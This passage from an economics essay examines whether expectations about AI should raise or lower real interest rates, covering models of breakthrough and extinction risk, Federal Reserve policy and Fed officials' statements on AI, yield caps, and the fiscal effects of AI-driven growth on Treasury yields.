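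Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, considers a harsher case. Each year there is a small chance of a sudden AI breakthrough that raises total consumption by 50%. The typical household's share of the total halves, so its own consumption falls by 25%. The household can buy shares in listed AI companies but not in private ones, which would protect it much better. (Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper.)

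In this model AI shares are a form of insurance, because their dividends more than triple in the breakthrough that makes the household poorer. At a breakthrough risk of 1% a year, they cost 26.5 times their annual dividend, compared with 13.3 times for other shares. Chen doesn't report a safe interest rate, but the paper's assumptions imply one:

price of a one-year bond = price without AI × [1 − p + p × (1 − x) × 0.75^−γ],

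where p is the annual chance of a breakthrough and x is the chance that the breakthrough kills everyone. With γ at 4, as in the paper, a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption values an extra unit 3.2 times as much as before. A household that no longer exists places no value on it at all.

| Annual chance of a breakthrough | Chance that it causes extinction | One-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
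| 0% | – | 12.8% |
| 1% | 0% | 10.4% |
| 1% | 20% | 11.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 12.1% |
| 1% | 100% | 13.9% |

These rates are far too high to be realistic, a common problem when γ is as large as 4 and the economy is growing, but the differences between them are informative. A 1% annual chance of a disaster that people survive lowers the safe rate by 2.4 points, while a 1% annual chance of extinction raises it by 1.1 points. The two effects cancel out if about 68% of breakthroughs cause extinction when γ is 4, or 25% when γ is 1. An investor worried about AI catastrophe could therefore want either more bonds or fewer, depending on whether they expect people to survive it.

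The size of the economy after the breakthrough hardly matters in these calculations. Chen also considers a breakthrough that raises total output tenfold while the household's consumption halves. A 1% annual chance of that, with no extinction risk, would lower the one-year safe rate to about −2%. But the paper shows that a 30% tax on AI owners, paid out to households, would leave the typical household consuming 3.5 times as much as before, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the money. The safe rate would then rise to 13.9%, the same as under certain extinction, because the household would have almost no use for the bond's payment. Investors who agree about what AI will do could therefore still disagree about interest rates because they expect different taxes.

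### New goods, habits and short sight

In the models so far, interest rates fall because some people become poorer, less certain or keener on wealth for its own sake. The objection about new goods applies even when everyone gains. In an argument published by Marginal Revolution, Nicholas Decker says he thinks rates could fall. If televisions and other goods keep the same price but become much better, a dollar will buy more enjoyment in the future, so people should save more today.

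Whether unmeasured quality improvements lower interest rates depends on γ. Suppose everything becomes twice as good at the same price, the official price index misses the improvement, and people treat a good that is twice as good like two of the old ones. A future dollar then buys twice as much. If γ is 1, people also value each extra unit half as much, so the future dollar is worth the same as today's and rates don't change. If γ is 2, the future dollar is worth half as much as today's, and rates rise. If γ is 0.5, it is worth about 1.4 times as much, and rates fall. Under these assumptions, quality improvements alone lower rates only if γ is below 1.

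New goods with no substitute today are a stronger case. If γ is 1 and someone's consumption rises tenfold by 2050, an extra dollar of ordinary spending will be worth a tenth as much to them then as it is now. But suppose that by then they can also buy extra years of healthy life, and that each dollar spent this way is worth as much to them as ten dollars of ordinary spending. A dollar in 2050 will then be worth the same to them as a dollar today, and the growth will have no effect on the interest rate.

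This works only if people can keep buying extra years on similar terms. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* points out that a lot depends on how much more the second added century costs than the first. Another comment argues that in the past new goods have slowed the fall in the value of extra consumption without stopping it. If AI follows the same pattern, growth will still raise rates, but by less than the simple rule predicts.

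The effect of habits on interest rates depends on how economists model them. Growth has no effect on rates if people care only about the gap in dollars between their own consumption and everyone else's. But if they care about the ratio, an extra dollar still loses value as everyone gets richer, because it takes more dollars to get 1% ahead of the neighbours. The Ramsey rule then holds with γ equal to 1. Chow and colleagues report that growth also raises rates in models where people compare their consumption with what they themselves are used to.

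Short-sightedness, by contrast, weakens the models that predict lower rates as much as the original argument that expected growth raises them. Workers who don't foresee losing their jobs won't save more, just as households that don't foresee a boom won't save less.

### How much of the Ramsey rule survives

Chow and colleagues had already tested their result in several kinds of model before Maresca's low-rate paper appeared. In models where people can't insure themselves against losing their income, the rule becomes

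real rate = impatience + γ × growth − an allowance for the personal risk of the keenest saver.

The person who most wants to save sets the interest rate, and that person's worries lower it. But an extra percentage point of growth still raises the rate by γ percentage points. The same holds in models that separate people's dislike of risk from their dislike of uneven consumption over time. Extinction risk raises real rates in every model considered.

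This responds well to the objection that the original argument needs a single, average household, but less well to models in which AI itself makes incomes less secure, because the formula treats the allowance for risk as fixed. If AI raises both expected growth and the risk of losing one's job, the safe interest rate can rise or fall.

In a more elaborate version of the formula, the effect of growth depends on how the keenest saver's income moves with total income. Chow and colleagues say that higher future consumption still raises the rate if nothing else changes, which is true as long as the saver's income rises with the total. In the two-household example, the worker's income falls as the total doubles, so growth lowers the rate instead.

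Chow and colleagues also accept that rates could fall if AI raises consumption in some possible futures and lowers it in others. The two sides disagree about whether the people who price bonds expect to be better off.

The low-rate models are most convincing for booms well short of 30% growth. The economy in Maresca's model grows by 11% a year, and the one in Caballero's doesn't keep growing. Wage earners would become poorer while the economy grew by 30% a year only if governments left them out of an enormous and rapidly growing surplus. That could happen, but it is a much stronger assumption than unequal gains from an ordinary boom.

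### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Several of these models allow long yields to fall on good news about AI, so we can't use a fall to determine which is right. Their implications for saving differ more.

| Explanation | Real interest rates | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Widely shared growth, or extinction | Rise | People save less |
| Wage earners who can buy only safe assets | Fall, though long yields fall only a little | Wage earners save more, in safe assets |
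| A race to own AI | Rise sharply before AI arrives | Everyone saves more, in capital |
| Rich people who value wealth itself | Rise during the boom, then fall | Capital owners save more |
| Insurance against a disaster people survive | Fall | People at risk save more |

The most useful evidence would link people's expectations about their own incomes to the assets they buy. Researchers could ask a large group of savers and fund managers, before and after a major AI release, how much they expect to consume in ten years if AI advances quickly, and then track their bond and share holdings. Maresca's 2026 explanation would look strong if people in the most exposed jobs expected to be worse off and moved into safe assets while yields fell. If those people expected to be better off and still bought more bonds, that explanation would look wrong, and new goods or demand for insurance would be more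 plausible explanations.

The yield curve could help test Caballero's explanation, in which good news about AI raises real rates for the next few years and lowers them for later decades. A fall in real rates at all maturities would better fit the explanation based on workers' demand for safe assets. Neither pattern would be conclusive, because central banks strongly influence short-term rates and long-term yields also respond to government finances.

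## How central-bank policy changes what yields reveal

The Ramsey rule describes the interest rate at which people would be content with what they save and borrow, but central-bank committees set actual short-term rates. In the US, the Federal Reserve sets a target range for the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. Long-term yields depend largely on the short-term rates investors expect, so growing optimism about AI will push those yields up mainly if investors expect the Fed to respond with higher rates.

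### A rule for setting rates

John Taylor, an economist at Stanford, proposed the best-known description of a central bank's reaction function in 1993:

policy rate = natural rate + inflation target + 1.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × output gap.

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can produce without adding to inflation. The weight on inflation is above one so that the real policy rate rises when inflation does. If the natural rate is 1%, inflation is at a 2% target and there is no output gap, the policy rate is 3%. If the natural rate rises to 2%, the policy rate should be 4%.

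Nobody can observe the natural rate, so the committee has to estimate it, and a wrong estimate affects the whole economy. In the standard framework that Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, uses,

output gap now = expected output gap next period − (real rate − natural rate) ÷ γ + other influences on demand,

where γ is again people's dislike of uneven consumption. If the central bank keeps the real rate below the natural rate, people bring spending forward, output runs above capacity and inflation rises.

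Suppose AI raises expected productivity growth by one percentage point, which lifts the natural rate from 1% to 2%, and cheaper production takes half a percentage point off inflation for five years. One central bank recognises the higher natural rate. Another leaves its estimate at 1% and cuts interest rates because inflation is lower. A third bank, in an economy where the productivity gain never arrives, wrongly raises its estimate to 2%. All three get policy right after five years, and investors foresee this.

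| Central bank | True natural rate | Policy rate for five years | Real policy rate for five years | Average real rate over 10 years | Average real rate over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the higher natural rate | 2% | 3.25% | 1.75% | 1.88% | 1.96% |
| Cuts because inflation is lower | 2% | 2.25% | 0.75% | 1.38% | 1.79% |
| Expects a gain that never comes | 1% | 4.00% | 2.00% | 1.50% | 1.17% |

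Only the second economy is having a productivity boom, but the third has a higher ten-year average, which would wrongly suggest that its prospects are better. The thirty-year averages are in the right order. But if investors in the third economy share their central bank's mistake, its thirty-year average will be 2%, the highest of the three. The table also leaves out the inflation that the second bank's low rates would eventually cause.

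Real committees don't follow the rule closely. With a natural rate of 1%, no output gap and the 4.1% rise in consumer prices in the year to October 2026, the rule gives a policy rate of about 6.2%. Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026) puts the Fed's range at 3.75% to 4%. The Fed's inflation target uses a different price index that usually rises more slowly, so the Fed's rate is probably not as far below the rule as these figures suggest. Even so, investors have to forecast what the committee will do, which may be quite different from what the rule prescribes.

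### Five years of low rates

If a central bank holds the real policy rate one percentage point below the natural rate for five years, the average real rate falls by 0.5 points over ten years and by about 0.17 points over thirty. In general,

fall in the average = gap from the natural rate × years it lasts ÷ maturity in years.

The expected rate for years six through ten doesn't change. Central banks can move real rates because wages and prices are slow to adjust. Once they adjust, a bank that keeps the real rate too low mostly raises inflation. Distant forward rates should therefore depend less on current policy than a ten-year yield does.

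Nominal yields may fall even less, or rise. If investors think policy is too loose and expect inflation to be one point higher for the same five years, the ten-year nominal yield will stay where it was, because the real yield falls by 0.5 points and breakeven inflation rises by 0.5. If they lose confidence in the central bank and expect inflation to be half a point higher for thirty years, the thirty-year nominal yield will rise by 0.33 points even though the real yield falls by 0.17. Policy that is too loose can therefore raise nominal yields, which can be mistaken for a sign of optimism about growth.

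By the same arithmetic, central-bank policy can hide only a limited rise in long-term real yields. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of explosive growth from year ten added 0.74 points to the thirty-year real yield. To cancel that, a central bank would have to hold real rates about 2.2 points below the natural rate for ten years, which would be a serious but conceivable mistake. To cancel the effect of a 50% chance, it would have to hold them about seven points below for ten years, and high inflation would make the mistake obvious long before the ten years were up.

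Investors and economists often use the five-year rate starting five years ahead to look past current policy. PIMCO points out that this rate still includes a term premium. Using a model by Federal Reserve staff, PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around AI releases to lower term premiums. If that is right, expected short-term rates fell only about half as much as yields did.

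Distant rates may not be independent of the central bank. Sebastian Hillenbrand found that nearly all the long fall in US yields before the pandemic took place in three-day windows around Fed meetings. Christensen and Rudebusch find the same pattern in four estimates of the natural rate, based on the real short-term rates that investors expect five to ten years ahead. They doubt that the Fed caused the decline. Its guidance may instead have prompted investors to think about ageing, productivity and other slow changes. In *Do Monetary Policy Shocks Affect the Neutral Rate of Interest?* (2026), Leiva-León, Sekkel and Uzeda also find that unexpected policy changes contributed little to the long decline, although these changes sometimes moved the neutral rate a good deal.

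The pattern disappeared after 2020. Long-term yields and natural-rate estimates rose, but Christensen and Rudebusch find that none of the rise took place around Fed meetings. This weakens Halperin's view that inflation-fighting central banks probably raised long-term rates, but doesn't refute it, because investors could have guessed the Fed's next moves from inflation reports published between meetings. The rise didn't occur around AI news either, since the four estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points in those windows.

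### Federal Reserve officials on AI

Kevin Warsh, who called AI "structurally disinflationary", argued before he became Fed chair that it would hold down inflation and so allow lower interest rates. In February 2026, after President Trump had nominated him, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported the idea but many economists did not, according to Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates* (2026). Christensen and Rudebusch think Warsh's position implies a lower natural rate, because the Fed could keep real rates low for a long time without overheating the economy.

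Stephen Miran made a similar argument as a Fed governor in 2025. By September 2026, he was arguing that real rates were high because rapid growth was coming. Chinn questions this claim in Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026), arguing that the historical link between real rates and growth is weak.

Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, made the case for higher rates on 6 May 2026, saying that people who expect AI to make them richer may spend more before the economy can produce more. Kitco (2026) quotes him as saying, "The bigger the hype, the more rates would need to rise." He repeated the warning at a Bank of Japan conference on 28 May and added, according to Reuters, that an oil shock or supply disruption would make the problem worse.

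The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) models an economy in which productivity growth rises by one percentage point a year for ten years and the central bank follows a Taylor rule that tracks the natural rate. If the gain takes people by surprise every year, they have no reason to spend early. The natural rate stays the same, costs and inflation fall, and the bank should cut its rate by about 75 basis points. If everyone expects the gain from the start, the natural rate rises because people want to spend some of their future income now, and the bank should raise its rate by about 50 basis points. Inflation and output behave much the same in both cases, so the difference of about 125 basis points comes mainly from the natural rate.

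In another simulation, people expect the gain, but the central bank leaves its estimate of the natural rate unchanged and waits for inflation to appear. Inflation is much higher, and the bank eventually raises rates more than if it had acted at once.

If investors expect the policy rate to be 50 basis points higher for ten years, the ten-year nominal yield should rise by about 50 basis points and the thirty-year yield by about 17, leaving aside the term premium. If each year's productivity gain is a surprise, long yields should fall by much less than 75 basis points, because investors always expect productivity growth to return to normal.

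Expected rate cuts don't explain very well why yields fell around AI releases. Investors might have become more optimistic about growth and still expected the Fed to cut rates in response to lower inflation, which could lower yields. But cuts over the next few years should mostly affect shorter bonds, and Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell mostly at longer maturities.

Fed governor Chris Waller objected that people don't spend much more when they expect to become richer. They may stick to their habits, and many can't borrow against future income. The Chicago Fed added both features to its model and found that the main results held even when 99% of households spent what they earned, because the remaining 1% were enough to determine the interest rate.

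That reply shows that the result is robust within the model, but the model assumes the same link between expected growth and saving as the Ramsey rule, so it is weak evidence for anyone who doubts that link. If workers save more because they fear AI will take their jobs, as in Maresca's 2026 model, the natural rate falls. A lower policy rate would then be correct, but not for the reason Warsh gives.

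Goolsbee's argument also depends on how many people already expect the gain. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) summarises his question as whether today is more like 1995, when few people had noticed the technology boom, or 1999, when everyone was celebrating it. The Chicago Fed cites a survey in which the typical economist, technology worker and member of the public all expected AI to raise productivity growth significantly within ten years. US labour productivity has grown by about 2.5% a year since 2023, compared with 1.1% from 2011 to 2019. Today looks more like 1999, although people may tell a survey that they expect AI to raise productivity without spending more because of it.

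Other officials have mostly leaned towards higher rates. Governor Michael Barr expects AI to increase investment and reduce saving, and he modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate in 2025, partly because of higher productivity. Daly was more cautious in *The AI Moment?* (February 2026), saying policymakers should look for early signs of AI's effects in the data and in businesses. On 13 November, Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said permanently faster productivity growth could raise interest rates even if inflation fell, because firms would want to borrow more. A few days later, he warned that AI investment was already adding to demand (EconoTimes, *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure*, 2026).

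Warsh became chair in June 2026, and the Fed has not cut rates to make room for an AI boom. In October its target range was a quarter of a percentage point higher than at the end of 2025. On 28 October the committee voted 10–2 to leave the range unchanged, and its statement described productivity growth as strong and inflation as elevated. The two dissenters, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, wanted a rise (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). Officials had signalled that another rise by the end of the year was quite possible (Irwin, 2026, *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*).

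Warsh has also changed his emphasis. On 16 October he linked the surge in AI investment to inflation pressure (Almazora, 2026, *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move*). In a speech on 16 November he said AI could keep growth well above its long-run average, but he spent more time than before on risks such as job losses and a fall in share prices. He didn't mention inflation in the speech, although many of his colleagues had just signalled support for further rate rises (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*).

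Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, calls the disinflation argument a long-run bet at a time when AI is adding to inflation. The argument's case for low rates is also weakest in the long run. Productivity gains can hold inflation below target for a while, but if faster growth lasts and raises the natural rate, the policy rate should end up higher once inflation returns to target.

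### Greenspan's two decisions

Warsh and Goolsbee both compare the AI boom with the late 1990s, when Alan Greenspan was Fed chair. In the mid-1990s, profits were strong, unemployment was falling and wages were rising, yet inflation was coming down. Greenspan argued against raising rates because he concluded that productivity must be growing faster than the official data showed, which later data confirmed.

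Greenspan refused to raise rates that were already fairly high. The policy rate was 5.5% for most of 1998, when consumer prices rose by about 1.6%, so the real rate was nearly 4%. In October 2026, the policy rate was slightly below the inflation rate of the previous year. Greenspan's example therefore supports patience much more than deep cuts.

By 1999 the productivity boom was widely known, and share prices reflected it. The Fed raised its rate six times between June 1999 and May 2000, from 4.75% to 6.5%. Goolsbee sees these increases as the natural response to people spending income they haven't yet earned. The rise in real yields between 1997 and 2000 could have come from hopes for growth, the Fed's response to those hopes, or both. The two are hard to separate because investors who expect a boom usually also expect the central bank to react to it.

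### Bond purchases, zero rates and yield caps

Central banks sometimes act directly on long-term yields. Between 2008 and 2022, the Fed bought trillions of dollars of Treasuries and mortgage bonds. This left fewer long bonds for other investors, who accepted a smaller term premium. Fed economists Brian Bonis, Jane Ihrig and Min Wei estimated in 2017 that the Fed's holdings were lowering the ten-year yield by about one percentage point. That is as much as the natural rate rises in Rachel's scenario of a strong but ordinary AI boom.

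Bond purchases make yields harder to interpret than a temporarily low policy rate does, because they can lower forward rates many years ahead. Using real yields doesn't solve the problem, because the Fed also bought TIPS. Those purchases probably help explain why the ten-year real yield was as low as −1.07% in August 2021.

The zero lower bound also weakens the signal. Interest rates can't fall far below zero because people can hold cash, which pays nothing, instead. Suppose a central bank's rule gives a policy rate of −2%, and good news about growth raises this to −1%. The actual rate stays at about zero, and short-term yields don't react. Longer yields still react if investors expect the bank to start raising rates before the bonds mature. Eric Swanson and John Williams found that US yields at maturities of a year or more responded to economic news almost as usual from 2008 to 2010, but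 much less from late 2011. The Fed's rate was near zero for about nine of the first twenty years of the official ten-year TIPS series, so data from those years may understate how strongly yields would respond today.

Yield caps can remove the signal almost entirely. From 1942 to 1951, the Fed bought bonds to keep the yield on long-term Treasuries at or below 2.5%, so that the government could borrow cheaply during and after the war. Consumer prices rose by nearly 20% in the year to March 1947, yet the yield stayed under the cap, so it gave no reasonable estimate of expected growth or inflation.

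The Bank of Japan held its ten-year government bond yield near zero from September 2016, widened the permitted range several times and abandoned the policy in March 2024. By 2022 many investors expected higher rates and sold Japanese bonds. The ten-year yield hardly moved because the bank bought enough bonds to hold it down, including more than ¥20 trillion in January 2023 alone. Some bonds with eight or nine years left yielded more than the ten-year bond, a sign that the ten-year price was artificial. The bank's purchases and the yields on longer bonds were better evidence of what investors believed than the ten-year yield was.

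A cap can also affect yields before it is imposed. If investors expect explosive growth but think the government would then force the central bank to hold rates down, they will demand less extra yield today. With nominal yields capped and inflation rising, real yields could fall during a boom.

### A forecast with a long record

For decades, economists have used the slope of the yield curve, the gap between long-term and short-term yields, as a recession signal. Long-term yields are usually higher. When they are lower, the curve is inverted. An inversion came before every US recession from the late 1960s to 2020, though investors in 2019 could hardly have foreseen the pandemic that caused the 2020 recession.

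Arturo Estrella explained in *Why Does the Yield Curve Predict Output and Inflation?* (2005) why this record depends on the central bank. In his model, the slope helps to forecast output and inflation under most policies, but the strength of both relations changes with the policy rule. A simpler case with a two-year bond gives the idea. If there is no term premium, the two-year yield is the average of this year's short-term rate and the one that investors expect next year, so

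two-year yield − one-year yield = ½ × expected change in the policy rate.

Under the Taylor rule with a constant natural rate, this becomes

slope = ½ × (1.5 × expected change in inflation + 0.5 × expected change in output gap).

Suppose the two-year yield is half a point below the one-year yield, so investors expect the policy rate to fall by one point. If the central bank responds only to output, investors must expect the output gap to fall by two points, which would probably mean a recession. If it responds only to inflation, they expect inflation to fall by two thirds of a point, and output needn't fall. If it has fixed the rate permanently, the two yields would be equal whatever investors expect for output and inflation.

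In *The Yield Curve, Recessions, and the Credibility of the Monetary Regime* (2004), Michael Bordo and Joseph Haubrich tested how well the slope of the yield curve predicted US growth under different monetary regimes. Using corporate bonds and commercial paper from 1875 to 1997, they found that the slope predicted growth over the whole period but tended to do better when inflation was persistent and people had little faith in the monetary authorities. Under those conditions, an inflation shock raises short-term and long-term yields by similar amounts and leaves the slope unchanged, so most changes in the slope come from the real economy. When people trust the central bank to bring inflation back down, the same shock raises mainly short-term yields, and the curve flattens or inverts even if growth is healthy.

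US inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022, and the Fed raised rates quickly. From July 2022 to September 2024, the two-year yield was above the ten-year yield, the longest such inversion on record. A New York Fed model that uses a similar gap put the chance of a recession by May 2024 at about 70%, but the economy grew by nearly 3% in both 2023 and 2024. Investors correctly expected lower inflation and eventual rate cuts, while economists who predicted a recession from the inversion were wrong. The Fed's bond purchases may also have made the inversion more likely by lowering the term premium on long bonds.

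In *Forecasting Output and Inflation* (2003), James Stock and Mark Watson found the same kind of instability in a much wider set of indicators. They tested up to 38, mainly asset prices, using data from seven rich countries from 1959 to 1999. Some predicted growth or inflation in some countries for a time, but an indicator's success in one period barely predicted its success in the next. For example, the slope of the US yield curve forecast growth much better before the mid-1980s than afterwards. Combining many of the unreliable forecasts worked better than relying on any one of them.

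### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas gave the general reason for this kind of failure. People decide how much to save, spend and lend partly by predicting what policymakers will do. When policy changes, their behaviour changes too, so a statistical relation estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one. The Lucas critique doesn't apply to things that policy doesn't affect, such as people's impatience. But the historical relation between growth forecasts and yields reflects both people's preferences and how central banks behaved at the time.

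Suppose the Fed used to track the natural rate but now takes five years to recognise any change in it. The ten-year real yield would then rise by about 0.27 points for each extra point of expected growth, half of Chow and colleagues' average estimate of 0.53. A forecaster who saw a half-point rise in that yield and used the old estimate would infer that expected growth had risen by 0.9 points, when it had risen by 1.9. The thirty-year yield's response would shrink by only a sixth, so the same mistake would lead to a much smaller error in the growth forecast.

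A change in the central bank's target could matter far more. If 30% growth raised the real rate to 31%, as in the earlier example, a Fed that kept its 2% inflation target would have to set its policy rate at about 33%, compared with a peak of about 19% in 1981. Nobody knows whether the Fed would raise rates that far or change its target, and investors' guesses about this would already affect thirty-year yields.

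But the Fed might not keep its inflation target. In a book that Halperin praises in the Mercatus Center interview, George Selgin argues that prices should fall when productivity rises, with total money income growing steadily. If money income grew by 4% a year and output by 30%, prices would have to fall at a rate of 26%. With a real interest rate of 31%, the nominal rate would be 31% − 26% = 5%. If output grew by only 2%, the real rate would be 3% and inflation 2%, so the nominal rate would also be 5%. Nominal yields would therefore be the same whether output grew by 2% or 30%. Even TIPS would be hard to interpret, because the Treasury guarantees to repay at least their original principal. In a long deflation they would pay much the same as ordinary bonds, and their quoted yields would be far below the true real rate.

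## Government finances and the safety of the bonds

The Ramsey rule gives the interest rate on a perfectly safe loan. A Treasury bond fits that description only if investors trust the US government to repay it out of taxes, in dollars that buy roughly what they expected. If AI strengthens that trust, good news about growth could lower Treasury yields even while it raises the safe interest rate. Kung, Lustig and Paron think this may be why yields have fallen around AI releases.

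### A claim on future surpluses

A government's primary surplus is its tax revenue minus all its spending except interest. The government can repay old bonds by selling new ones, but investors will keep buying only if they expect surpluses eventually. In principle, then,

value of the debt = present value of future taxes − present value of future non-interest spending.

The value of government debt is a small difference between two very large sums, the value of future taxes and the value of future spending, so it is sensitive to growth. Suppose future taxes are worth 100 and future spending 90, so the debt is worth 10. If faster growth raises the value of taxes by 1% and the value of spending by 0.2%, the debt is worth 10.82, a gain of about 8%.

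Bondholders don't automatically receive that gain, because the payments on their bonds are fixed. They benefit from larger surpluses only if they had expected some loss. Suppose investors see a 10% chance of losing 30% of a ten-year bond's real value to default or unexpected inflation. The expected loss is 3%, so they want about 0.3 percentage points of extra yield a year. If AI news halves the chance, the yield falls by 0.15 points, and if it removes the danger, the yield falls by 0.3 points, which is the most it can fall for this reason.

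Investors' expected losses depend on the government's fiscal reaction function, which is how it changes taxes and spending when its debt grows. If Congress always raised taxes to cover a shortfall, taxpayers would bear all the risk, and an AI windfall would mean lower taxes later. Bondholders would bear the risk if Congress never did this, so they would have good reason to care about productivity.

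### Why growth helps the budget

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes Congress's official budget projections, publishes rules of thumb for how changes in productivity growth affect the budget. If productivity grew 0.1 percentage points more slowly each year for a decade, tax revenue would be $572 billion lower over the period and mandatory spending only $43 billion lower. The deficit would grow by $388 billion rather than the full $529 billion difference, presumably because CBO also expects slower growth to reduce interest rates.

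Revenue rises a little faster than GDP because tax brackets rise with prices but not with real incomes, so growth moves people into higher brackets. Spending on Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, depends mainly on how many people qualify. Congress sets defence and other discretionary spending every year, with no automatic link to growth. A Social Security pension is initially based on past wages and then rises only with prices. Kung and colleagues estimate that 1% more GDP raises Social Security spending by 0.25% within ten years and by 0.81% after thirty.

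Their blog post gives conflicting figures for the elasticity of revenue (the percentage rise in revenue for each 1% rise in GDP), 1.07 in some places and 1.53 in another. In *The silent wager*, a report from the German state bank KfW, Bales (2026) also attributes the 1.53 figure to them.

Suppose, for example, that without AI a government would collect 18% of GDP in thirty years' time and spend 6% on pensions and 14% on everything else except interest, leaving a primary deficit of 2%. Half a percentage point of extra growth each year would make the economy 16% larger by then. With the lower elasticity, revenue would be 18.2% of GDP, pensions 5.8% and other non-interest spending 12.1%, leaving a primary surplus of 0.3%. With the higher elasticity, revenue would be 19.5% and the surplus 1.6%.

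With the lower elasticity, nearly all the improvement comes from spending. To achieve it, Congress would have to let spending on defence, health care and most other programmes shrink steadily relative to the economy. That seems optimistic, because the government competes with private employers for nurses, soldiers and engineers, whose pay tends to rise with everyone else's. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) therefore treats the cost of producing public services and labour's share of income as two of the main influences on the deficit.

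### The $1.3 trillion estimate

Kung and colleagues start from CBO's thirty-year projections. They discount each year's surplus at the Treasury yield plus 2.6 percentage points, because tax revenue falls in recessions and investors want a higher return for bearing that risk. The surpluses over the thirty years have a total present value of −$12.5 trillion, since CBO expects large deficits. The debt had a market value of $32.1 trillion, so they set the value of all surpluses after 2055 at $44.6 trillion to make the total match.

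Now they add 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth. The value of the first thirty years improves to −$11.2 trillion and the later value hardly changes, so the debt is worth $1.3 trillion more. The abstract of their April 2026 working paper, which Lewis (2026) reprints in *Money Supplies*, puts this at 4.2% of the debt's market value and says it implies a fall of 71 basis points in nominal Treasury yields. A 4.2% rise in price has that effect on bonds whose payments are on average about six years away. (The blog post gives 70 basis points in its main text and 101 in its notes.)

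The estimate allows for higher discount rates. Kung and colleagues assume that real interest rates eventually rise about as much as growth does, which is the Ramsey rule with γ equal to 1. This removes roughly half of the $2.5 trillion gain that would result if discount rates were held fixed. A straight line through those two results puts the gain at about $1.9 trillion if rates rise by 0.53 points per point of growth, as Chow and colleagues found on average, and close to zero if γ is 2. The fiscal argument therefore depends on how much rates rise with growth, which is uncertain, and so does the argument it is meant to answer.

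Converting the debt's value to a yield is the weakest step. Larger surpluses can make the bonds' fixed payments safer but not larger, so the debt can gain value only if yields fall. For half a point of extra growth, the estimated gain is $6.5 trillion, or 20% of the debt's value. To produce that gain, yields would have to fall by about three percentage points, taking the ten-year yield from 5% to around 2% just as faster growth was raising real rates. Investors would accept that only if they expected prices to stop rising. For a full extra point of growth, Kung and colleagues find that the debt's value more than doubles, which would require yields to fall by about 12 points.

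Kung and colleagues say that bondholders gain from uncertainty about AI, because an extra percentage point of growth raises the debt's value by 108% and a point less lowers it by 87%. That would be right if bondholders had a claim on government surpluses like shareholders' claim on profits. In some models they nearly do, because good fiscal news lowers the price level, so each dollar of repayment buys more. But the best outcome for an ordinary bond is full repayment. Greater uncertainty doesn't improve that outcome and makes a bad one more likely, so it should raise the yield.

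For small changes, this explanation is more plausible than a fall in expected growth. If 0.1 points of extra growth lowers yields by 71 basis points, the nine-basis-point fall that Kung and colleagues measured over fifteen days corresponds to about 0.013 points of extra growth per release, or roughly 0.2 points over their 17 releases. Investors could easily have raised their growth expectations by that much since 2022. If lower expected growth had caused the falls instead, investors would have had to give up most of the growth they had expected.

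Bales is more cautious about how yields would react. He assumes they fall 30 basis points for each 0.1 points of added growth, which he calls the upper end of what the literature supports. In his simulation, federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 185% in 2056 without AI, and to 139% if AI adds 0.4 points to annual growth. If yields also fall as he assumes, debt reaches only 113%. He starts from an interest rate of 4.3%, well below the current ten-year yield of about 5.1%, so all three paths now look too favourable. CBO's own projections already include 0.1 points of growth from AI, so AI would have to add more than that to improve the official outlook.

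### What Congress and the labour market have to do

An investor who buys Treasuries because of AI is also betting on how politicians will use any windfall. In 2001, after the technology boom, CBO projected cumulative surpluses of $5.6 trillion. The Daily Economy's *AI Won't Fix America's Looming Debt Crisis* describes how Al Gore and George W. Bush had fought the 2000 election partly over what to do with the money. Congress cut taxes in 2001 and 2003, and those cuts, a recession and two wars all helped to eliminate the surpluses. Kung and colleagues are right that the political pressure is lopsided, because voters are more likely to want tax cuts after a windfall than tax increases after a disappointment.

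The tax base could also shrink. The US taxes wages more heavily than most income from capital, so revenue falls relative to GDP if AI moves income from workers to owners. In the example above, suppose the average tax rate is 22% on wages and 12% on capital income, and wages make up 60% of GDP. Revenue is then 18% of GDP. If wages fall to 50% of GDP, revenue falls to 17%.

Workers who lose their jobs may also need help. Supporting a tenth of the workforce at half the average wage would cost 5% of the wage bill, or about 3% of GDP. The table adds each of these problems to the example, using the lower revenue elasticity.

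| After thirty years | Primary balance (% of GDP) | Fiscal risk compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI gain | −2.0 | – |
| Half a point of extra growth, nothing else changes | +0.3 | Lower |
| Congress gives back the whole windfall | −2.0 | Unchanged |
| Wages fall from 60% to 50% of GDP | −0.7 | Lower, but by less |
| A tenth of workers need support | −2.7 | Higher |
| Wages fall and a tenth of workers need support | −3.2 | Higher |
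| Congress gives back a windfall that never comes | −4.3 | Higher |

If Congress returns exactly the extra revenue that AI brings in, the fiscal effect disappears and yields change only through the Ramsey rule. With γ at 1, real yields then rise by half a percentage point. If displaced workers cost the government more than that extra revenue, the fiscal effect also raises yields, and an economist could easily mistake fear about the budget for optimism about growth. A shift of income from wages to capital reverses the fiscal effect on its own only if it is very large, about 23 percentage points of GDP in this example. Congress could respond to such a shift by taxing capital more heavily. That would make the debt safer, but in Chen's model a tax on AI owners also raises the safe interest rate, because ordinary households end up richer.

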